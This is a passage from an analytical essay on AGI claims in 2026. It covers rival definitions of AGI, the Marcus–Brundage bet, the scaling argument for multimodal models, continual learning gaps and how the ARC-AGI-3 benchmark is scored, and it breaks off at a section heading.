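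Critics have also moved between definitions. Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop a definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult, but he judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a researchers' organisation with its own conference and journal, tried to supply the missing evidence. On 10 September it published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests proposed since 1950. The society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

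Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, where it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very hard mathematics problems. Astra's results were lower for work on a computer: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; 59.3% on the realistic office tasks of Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow with many steps. None of these benchmarks sets a score for AGI, so it makes little sense to say that Astra passed or failed them as tests of AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, has said that even a perfect score on it would not prove AGI.

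The older proposals describe what a machine would have to achieve, but people have rarely tested current systems against them. In Turing's imitation game, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. For both tests, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Its survey also includes the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test, which requires it to do the jobs people are paid for. Scores on computer-based benchmarks provide little evidence about the coffee test and cover only part of the employment test. The society concludes that several proposed dimensions of intelligence remain untested on Astra.

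It also shows the risk of crediting one system with another's achievements. A few days after the launch, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Someone who counts both achievements as evidence about "OpenAI's AI" is assessing a company's collection of models, while most definitions of AGI describe a single system.

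### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They sorted the tasks by difficulty:

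- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film and discussing its plot and characters, doing the same for a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
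- Four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A system must do eight of the tasks to pass. One that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would have six, so it would still need two from the last group. Hardly any human could do that, which partly supports Forrester's objection. The easiest route is probably through translating proofs. The bettors suggested testing this on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the system must get right.

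Marcus estimated that Astra met one or two of the ten, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports. This is the opinion of one of the bettors, and a panel of judges will decide the bet. The stakes show how confident Brundage was in 2024. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus risks only $2,000. Those terms are worth accepting only if the chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). In January 2025, however, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

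Google DeepMind proposed another standard in March 2026. Its researchers divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and suggest that an AGI must at least match the median adult in all of them. They also offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks measure worst, according to Kahn. The table shows how far the evidence from September 2026 satisfies each definition.

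| Definition or test | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Undecided | Nobody has measured the share of paid work it does better than people |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Undecided | No finished set of tasks |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Undecided | Good tests were still missing for about half of them in March |
| Score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Undecided | The scores published by August stop at GPT-5 |
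| Chollet's learning efficiency | Strong evidence in favour, no verdict | Nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, but no threshold for AGI |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Probably not | One or two of ten by Marcus's estimate, and eight needed |

### Musk, LeCun and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a similar argument began over superintelligence, which usually means AI well beyond human ability. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, made in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their field. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", as NDTV (2026) reported.

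Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on 22 November that no car could yet drive itself everywhere without human help. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users answered that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

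Musk and LeCun were measuring different things. Musk took one extraordinary result as evidence of superhuman intelligence in general. That is a weak inference, since chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades but can do little else. A mathematical proof of this kind draws on far more knowledge than chess does, but mathematics is still one field, and a human mathematician took part. LeCun was talking about physical skill and how much experience a system needs to acquire it, which he also discusses when arguing for world models. His examples are a serious objection to any claim that AI surpasses people at everything, but they matter much less under most definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work.

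The proof itself is in a fairly strong position because it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. On 26 November thezvi treated the hypothesis as proved and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, which makes it much easier for people to examine. A Lean proof removes most of the risk of a hidden error in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the code doesn't rely on unproved assumptions. The proof was announced by the company whose model helped to produce it, and NDTV mentions applause from scientists but no independent review.

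It would not clearly settle even one of the Marcus–Brundage tasks. The ninth task asks for a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discovery "with little or no human involvement". There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide how much of the work was Alpoge's.

### Can more evidence settle the question?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as "art" and "democracy" *essentially contested*. People who understand them perfectly well go on disagreeing about where they apply, because the words are used to evaluate things as well as describe them. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI is similar enough to these concepts for us to expect the same kind of disagreement, and that better evidence about what systems can do will not end it by itself. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to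 see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, they and their critics largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

On this view, rival definitions measure different quantities, and choosing between them means deciding what kind of achievement matters. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychological test of ten abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency, and it remained undecided under economic definitions for lack of evidence that AI had replaced workers.

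The test is limited because one person chose the definitions and scored them, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 might now change the verdict on learning efficiency but would leave the other verdicts unchanged, as the argument implies. Aguilera Briones also leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether people who disagree about AGI accept a common example of it.

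The opposing view is that the threshold is vague but this matters little. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AI progress with driving towards a region that has fuzzy borders. A driver may not know exactly where the Alps begin but can still tell that they are getting closer. Most useful words are vague in this way, and people still make true statements with them. GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story consistent, was not AGI by any serious definition. A system that did every paid job better than people, learned new ones as quickly and worked at lower cost would meet nearly all the definitions. Progress from the first towards the second is also measurable. Business Standard reports that on OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

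This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the lack of a definition makes progress an illusion or gives a reason not to prepare. It is less helpful for predicting dates, because we can know the direction of travel without knowing the speed. It also assumes there is one region to drive towards. If the rival definitions describe separate regions, progress towards one may not bring us closer to another. GPT-5, for instance, was far ahead of GPT-4 in mathematics but no better at storing long-term memories.

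Everyone will score a forecast of AGI by 2030 the same way if AI that year meets every definition of AGI or none. But Brockman and Huang already apply the label to a system of 2026, while the expert panel with the demanding threshold has a median date of 2050. AI in 2030 will quite likely meet some definitions and not others, in which case the same systems would make "AGI by 2030" true for one reader and false for another.

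Forecasters can deal with this by giving one probability for a loose definition of AGI and another for a strict one. Suppose someone gives an 85% chance that AI will do most desk work as well as the median employee by 2030, and a 25% chance that it will match the best experts at nearly all of it. That person could defend any single figure for "AGI" between 25% and 85%, but readers would learn very little from it.

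### What a testable forecast needs

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, shows that a forecast is easier to judge when it defines its terms. Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The reviewer marked this "mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities of AI made it difficult to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin had predicted AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Few people would accept this odd definition, but it allowed the reviewer to mark his forecast simply "false".

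A forecast has to name the test, its version and the score that counts as success. "Human-level" is too vague because it doesn't specify which humans. The Marcus–Brundage list defines its test fairly well, with ten tasks and a pass mark, though deciding what counts as "Pulitzer-calibre" will require a good deal of judgement.

A judge with no stake in the answer should decide whether the forecast came true, and the forecast should say whose figures the judge will use. The date on which the judge reads a score can also matter, because OpenAI revised five of Astra's published results after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus and Brundage provided for a panel chosen by mutual agreement, with broad discretion and months to decide if necessary.

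The forecast should give an exact deadline, because "before 2030" ends on 31 December 2029, but some people read "by 2030" as including all of 2030. It should also specify whether the test must take place by the deadline or the system only has to exist by then. The bet takes the second approach and depends on what was technically feasible by the end of 2027, even if nobody had tried it.

**A rule for harness and cost.** ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between requests. A forecast that AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was therefore right with the second harness and, judging by Astra's result alone, wrong with the standard one. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems,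 and suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

**A rule for obsolete tests.** ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and Brockman called it saturated on 3 September. If a forecast made now for 2030 names a benchmark, that benchmark will probably be obsolete before the forecast is resolved. The forecast could then keep using the original version, switch to a successor chosen by a named organisation, or become void. Any of these can work if the forecaster chooses it in advance, but choosing later gives the losing side an easy excuse.

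A forecast that meets all five conditions might read as follows. By 31 December 2029, a single AI system will be able to perform at least eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, with any harness, using at most $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Three judges, named at the start and independent of the AI companies, will give their verdict by the end of 2030. If a task becomes impossible to judge, they will drop it and require four-fifths of the remaining tasks, rounded up. Someone who considers this a poor definition of AGI could still assign the forecast a probability and check in 2031 whether it came true.

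## The argument that scaling multimodal models leads to AGI

Anyone who puts a probability on AGI by the end of 2029 needs a view on whether present methods lead there. Most people who expect AGI that soon rely on some version of an argument with four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably with scale, whatever kind of data it learns from.
2. Lower error brings general ability, partly because what a model learns from one kind of data helps it with others.
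3. More scale, reinforcement learning or ordinary engineering can close the gaps that remain.
4. Computing power and data can grow enough before 2030.

R&D World quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that speech, image generation and text are "all kind of one model", which the company adjusts slightly for each use. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, partly because it belonged to a separate line of development. Sarma and colleagues use the term "scaling maximalists" for people who accept the whole argument. Many of the maximalists' opponents agree that deep learning (training large neural networks) is the right foundation, but expect AGI to need new ideas as well.

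### Error and scale in each modality

Evidence that scaling predictably reduces error outside text goes back to 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems. In all four, error fell as a power law towards a fixed minimum as model size and computing power grew.

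The rate of improvement depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including speech, code and written descriptions of molecules. Its fitted values imply that ten times as many parameters cut the part of the error due to model size by 57% for code, 34% for text and 26% for images. Shukor and colleagues instead found faster improvement on images than on text. In their native models, ten times as much computing power lowered total error by about 13% on captioned images and 9% on plain text.

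The exponents also vary between studies of the same kind of data. For images, α is 0.13 in the 2023 study, about 0.31 in the work of Shukor and colleagues, and 0.50 in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used different network designs and ways of turning images into tokens, which probably explains much of the variation. A company can therefore extrapolate from its own smaller models with some confidence, but an outsider can't use published exponents to predict how fast that company's next model will improve.

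Gary Marcus objects that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which he says ran out. He also cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that scaling was already fading. He is right that no theory guarantees that the trends will continue. But disappointing products are weak evidence about the trends, because scaling laws predict a model's error rather than how useful people find it. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual reply that the laws have held over several orders of magnitude and nobody has given a principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale.

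That reply is stronger for text than for multimodal models, where public tests have been much smaller. Khandelwal and colleagues checked their law on three further training runs, and eight of its nine predictions came within 2.6% of the measured error. Their largest model used 3.8 billion parameters per token and 200 billion tokens. They have not checked the law on models with far more than 10 billion active parameters or on long videos.

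### When modalities compete and when they help each other

Training one model on several kinds of data can work worse than training separate models, because the different kinds compete for the same parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues took the average error of two single-modality models and added three terms for the interaction:

L = average − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C measures how much the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure how much they compete, with constants fitted to each pair. C stays fixed while the competition shrinks as the model and its data grow, so training on any pair with a positive C should eventually work better than training on each kind separately. Aghajanyan and colleagues called the point where this happens the competition barrier. For speech and text, they used the formula to estimate it at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens.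 They trained a model at that scale, and it clearly outperformed separate speech and text models.

Khandelwal and colleagues later found less reason to expect this from every pair. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and sound, using mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Leaving aside repeated data, their law for the error on one kind of data is:

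L = E + A/(N·e^(c(1−h)))^α + B/(D·e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂))^β

Here h is that kind's share of the training mixture, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two. The constant c describes how much capacity the model loses by sharing its parameters. The constants v₁ and v₂ are positive if the other data help and negative if they interfere.

Text and images interfered with each other to about the same degree (−0.56 and −0.58). Images interfered more strongly with sound (−0.80), and sound had no reliable effect on text or images. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or 5% of the text. The effect on the error is modest and shrinks as the model and its data grow. But in this formula, unlike the one from 2023, interference never turns into a benefit.

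These averages combine understanding images with generating them. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated the two, text helped models understand images (+0.40) but interfered with generating them (−0.72). *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, reports that text helps with both. The researchers kept the image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and every measure of understanding and generation improved. The results may differ because their models had separate feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token on its own) for text and images, while in Khandelwal and colleagues' study text and images shared the same sub-networks.

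Training on images helps less with language. In the Meta and Oxford experiments, more image-understanding data slightly lowered scores on language tests, and training on image generation had little effect on other abilities. Developers can apparently add image and audio processing to a language model with a tolerable loss in performance, but there is little evidence so far that training on images improves its reasoning in text.

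### From lower error to general ability

A model can't predict well without learning how the world behaves. Suppose a video shows someone pushing a glass off a table. A network that has learned nothing about falling will predict the next frames badly, so training adjusts its parameters towards some representation of falling. Proponents think that training a model to predict enough varied data also produces reasoning and planning in the same way.

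Performance on particular tasks tends to improve as error falls, although often in jumps. Sarma and colleagues cite research which found that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time gives a correct answer 11% of the time. At 95% per token, it gives a correct answer 60% of the time. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Henighan and colleagues found that as image models grew larger, they kept getting better at recognising objects after extra training on that task, even as their prediction error levelled off.

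*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes a case where falling error is misleading. Ma and Narayanan gave a small network a picture of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken ones, and trained it to output four digits. The first depended only on the picture, the second depended only on the recording, and the third appeared in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of the final digit in the picture and the final digit in the recording. Neither source alone gave any information about it. A network could remove three-quarters of the avoidable error by learning the first three digits and still do no better than chance on the fourth.

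Only examples that combined a picture with a recording helped with the sum. Performance still stayed at chance until the network had trained on about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. Ma and Narayanan measured error on a continuous scale, so the scoring rule can't explain this threshold. Their networks were tiny by current standards. Ordinary video already pairs sight with sound, so the result matters more for rare combinations, such as readings from a robot's touch sensors matched with video of the same grip. If an ability depends on such data, total error may be a poor indicator of whether a model has it.

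The premise also depends on transfer, where learning one task helps with another, because no developer can collect data for every task a person might do. DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early test. One network with about 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. In response to the debate about Gato, Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers, declared that the game was over and that the rest was a matter of scale. But Gato had trained on examples of those tasks, so the results showed that one network could hold many skills and gave little evidence about whether one skill helped with another. When the team tested it on tasks left out of training, its earlier training helped with some but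 not with an Atari boxing game.

Newer experiments provide better evidence of transfer. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. The models trained on mixed data all answered questions about images better than the first model, despite having a fifth as much training data for that task. This is the kind of result the scaling argument predicts.

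Marcus has a more fundamental objection to the single-model idea. He argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the positions of atoms in biological molecules. But a specialised system's success doesn't show that a general one must fail, and an artificial system need not be organised like the mind to do the same work.

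### Do models of different modalities converge?

Some researchers think transfer works because all good models come to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) called this *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. On this view, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" both reflect the same animal, so models that learn from images and models that learn from text should develop similar internal representations as they improve.

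Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model; the two models had not been trained together. For each captioned picture, they listed its nearest neighbours among the vectors inside each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) summarises their finding that more capable language models aligned more closely with larger vision models. Agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong alignment with noise or weak alignment.

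Two larger tests in 2026 reached different conclusions about whether agreement between models keeps rising with their ability. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement drops as the comparison includes more items. Among a thousand pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may simply be the other dogs, so both models can agree on them. With millions of pictures, the models have to agree on which dogs are most alike, and they agree less. The study also found that agreement stopped rising with ability in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026), published in November, found that it still rises in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both studies found less agreement between a vision model and a language model than between two models of the same kind.

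Partial convergence modestly supports the scaling argument and helps explain why text can improve performance on images. But two models could represent exactly the same similarities between objects even if neither could plan a journey or learn a trade, so even complete convergence would leave unexplained most of how models would reach AGI.

### Embodiment and world models

Benjamin Spiegel (2025), in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, argues that combining modalities doesn't produce the understanding people get from having a body. He holds that AGI must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. He suspects that language models do well by learning rules about symbols rather than modeling what the symbols stand for. Researchers have found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves, but Spiegel considers this weak evidence,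 because symbols can completely describe an Othello position but not a kitchen. He would start from interaction with an environment and let a system's ways of handling images, words and actions develop from that.

Part of his complaint concerns models built by attaching one component to another, and experiments partly support it. In the Meta and Oxford study, models that received images late in training relied too heavily on what they had learned from text, a problem the researchers call vision laziness. Training on all the types of data from the beginning reduced the problem. This answers that part of his complaint, but such a model still learns from recordings rather than from the results of its own actions.

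Yann LeCun holds that models trained to predict the next token can't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack world models, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan, according to a summary by Sarma and colleagues. A world model lets a system predict the effects of actions. He thinks predicting every pixel of a video is no better, since most pixels depend on details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf moves in the wind. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores such details. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

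Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, tested whether a general multimodal model could learn a world model without being specially designed for it. They trained it to predict the next view from a robot's camera, given four earlier frames and a movement written as text. To plan a route, software used the model to predict the results of many sequences of movements and kept those that ended closest to a picture of the goal. Ordinary video improved the planning more than extra navigation data did. With a fixed total of 200 billion training tokens, the model did about as well with 1% navigation data as with larger shares.

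This is good evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim, because a model that predicts tokens for text did learn to predict the effects of actions. It also partly supports him, because the model predicted the output of a vision encoder instead of raw pixels, and encoders that capture what an image means worked better than those designed for compression. The test was limited to moving a camera through a scene. Steering round a table is much easier than predicting what happens when a robot pulls the tablecloth. In late 2025, the best models were still only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible.

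### The remaining gaps

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is the most explicit defence of the claim that ordinary progress will be nearly enough. Khoja helped to write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. For each ability on which GPT-5 lost points, he and Hiscott considered whether improvement would need business-as-usual research, a "standard breakthrough" the size of OpenAI's first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift the size of the pretrained transformer.

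| Gap in GPT-5 | Evidence they give | Advance they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about pictures | Spatial test score rose from 43.8% (GPT-4o) to 70.8% in 15 months; people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | Best models barely above chance | Business as usual, with less confidence |
| Visual working memory | Score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below people | Business as usual |
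| Hearing | A small company's voice models beat those of the largest developers | Business as usual |
| Invented facts | Wrong answers to over 30% of hard factual questions, but far fewer from Anthropic's models | Business as usual |
| Slowness with images, sound and tools | Speed and cost improve greatly every year | Business as usual |
| Storing long-term memories | Score of zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 | A standard breakthrough |

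Proponents of scaling think several of the gaps have a common cause. On a visual intelligence test, models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. An engineer found that enlarging the grids of ARC-AGI puzzles made models do much worse, although the logic stayed the same. The weakness therefore seems to lie more in perception than in reasoning, and better perception would raise several scores together. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 suggest that proponents were right to be optimistic about models' reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles.

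Their case is strongest for abilities where scores were already rising. For intuitive physics, which showed no such trend, they argue only that general progress tends to improve all abilities, so a large improvement would not surprise them. LeCun could reply that this argument assumes what he disputes.

Based on this analysis, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the Hendrycks test by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If the monthly chance stays constant after 2028, his figures imply roughly a two-thirds chance before 2030. They also imply a 60% chance that a model will pass in 2029 or 2030 if none has by the end of 2028. In a later note, Khoja said that the latest models had made him more confident.

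Khoja's forecast is easier to score than most, though someone still has to run the test. It also claims more than it first seems to. A model with full marks on every other ability but zero for storing long-term memories would score only 90. To get above 95, it would also need more than half marks for storing long-term memories.

### Continual learning

The forecast therefore depends heavily on continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott agree is the most uncertain gap. Companies partly work around this gap by giving models very long inputs, so that a model can reread earlier work, but Khoja and Hiscott consider this impractical over weeks or months. A real solution might have to update the model's parameters as it works.

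New training can damage old skills. In Ma and Narayanan's digit experiment, the network learned to do the sum when all the paired examples came at the start of training, but it had lost the skill by the end. Khandelwal and colleagues took a much larger model that had trained only on text and continued its training on data that was 80% images and sound. Its error on text jumped, the only result their scaling law predicted badly. The jump was much smaller when they kept text at 80% of the new data, so mixing in old material helps. An assistant that learned from each user every day would need to keep mixing in old material without someone choosing the right proportions for it.

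Khoja and Hiscott reply that the large companies now treat memory as a priority and have plausible ideas. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested in August 2025 that developers might train models specifically to learn from long inputs, or update the parameters while a model works through one. Khoja and Hiscott expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, but nobody has done that research yet, and one past breakthrough, the reasoning models of 2024, is a poor basis for estimating how long the next will take. It is reasonable to expect well-funded researchers to make progress on a problem they can state clearly. To meet the 50% date of 2028, however, they would have to solve it and release the solution in a product within about three years of the essay.

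AI systems might find the missing method themselves if they become good enough at AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that current models may also lack the creativity to invent the designs that would replace them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that view less certain. But a proof checker can confirm a proof in minutes, while researchers may need to use a system for months to find out whether it keeps what it learns.

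### Can the inputs grow enough?

At the rate Shukor and colleagues measured, cutting a model's error by a quarter takes about 350 times as much computing power. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. If that growth continued, this cut would take between three and a little over four years. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

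The world produces an almost unlimited supply of images and video, but these can make up for the shortage of text only if they teach a model some of what more text would have taught it. There is little evidence that they do. Tong and colleagues, who give the text shortage and the abundance of visual data as one reason for their work, found that adding 520 billion tokens of video and other visual data to 520 billion tokens of text did little harm to the model's performance on text. When video was the only visual data added, performance on text similar to the training data even improved slightly.

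Repeating data helps only a little. In experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues, a second pass over the same images was worth 63% as much as a pass over new images, and a fifth pass was worth 3%. No amount of repetition was worth more than one extra pass over new images. For sound, the limit was about 1.8 passes. If recordings of robots at work behave the same way, repeating a small collection won't help developers much.

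A more radical objection implies that no realistic growth would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues present a proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required quickly becomes infeasible as the problem gets larger. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She has to find a program of limited length that responds to situations as people do slightly more often than chance. They show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve.

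Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. A task can be intractable across all conceivable patterns of situations and responses but still manageable for the pattern that people actually produce. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" in precise mathematical terms and account for the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

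Guerzhoy's answer is convincing. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also intractable in the worst case, yet delivery companies find very good routes every day. The proof relies on so little about human behaviour that similar reasoning would seem to rule out learning to label photographs, which machines learned to do years ago. The proof is still a fair warning against assuming that a learning method must succeed given enough data, but it is no reason to lower the probability of AGI by 2030.

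### Which premises depend on the definition of AGI

Researchers can test whether error falls with scale without defining AGI. They have done so many times, though public tests of multimodal models have covered only modest sizes. The growth of inputs can also be measured, but how much growth is enough depends on how AGI is defined. Tests of transfer between modalities have had mixed results so far, with text helping models learn images much more than the reverse.

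The claim about remaining gaps depends most on the definition of AGI, which determines what counts as a gap. Spiegel's objection is close to decisive if AGI must be able to repair cars, but mostly irrelevant to the Hendrycks score. Under OpenAI's Charter, it matters only if manual work counts. Continual learning is required for the Hendrycks score and central to Chollet's definition. It may matter less under the Charter, because a system without it might still outperform people at most desk work if it kept good notes and was updated every few months.

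The argument succeeds only if all four premises hold. A forecaster who gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent gets a 41% chance that all four are true. They are probably not independent, since strong transfer would also make the remaining gaps easier to close, which would raise the figure. The forecaster must also add the chance that AGI arrives by some other route. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to score better on benchmarks, so their performance on tasks unlike anything in their training would be the informative result.

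## Tests of multimodal systems on vision, computer use and physical tasks

According to the scaling argument, models will keep improving at seeing, operating software and acting in the physical world, as they have with text. Two important controlled tests of this prediction from 2026 are ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and OSWorld 2.0, a set of long office tasks on a desktop computer. Scores on both rose quickly during the year. But a model's score can change by tens of points if testers change the software around the model or the rule for giving credit.

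### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, describes 135 small video games that the foundation built to find out how efficiently a player learns something new. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys and, in some games, can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move.

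A run has five steps:

1. The test software sends the model the current grid, and the model replies with one action.
2. The software carries out the action and sends back the new grid. Nothing moves while the model is thinking.
3. The model tries things out until it has worked out the rules and the goal, then plans a way to reach it.
4. When it finishes a level, the next one begins and builds on what the earlier levels taught.
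5. If the model uses five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline, the software ends the attempt.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing that green means "go", for example, doesn't help. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It tests companies' models on 55 of the private games, which are harder than the public ones and rely on different rules.

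The score for each level measures efficiency:

S = (h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an AI finishes the first in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40 before getting stuck. It gets 100%, 25% and about 6% for those levels, which comes to 11% for the game. Thinking time doesn't affect the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

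The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, but the way the foundation chose its games makes a score well below 100% plausible.

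### The rise in scores and the harness dispute

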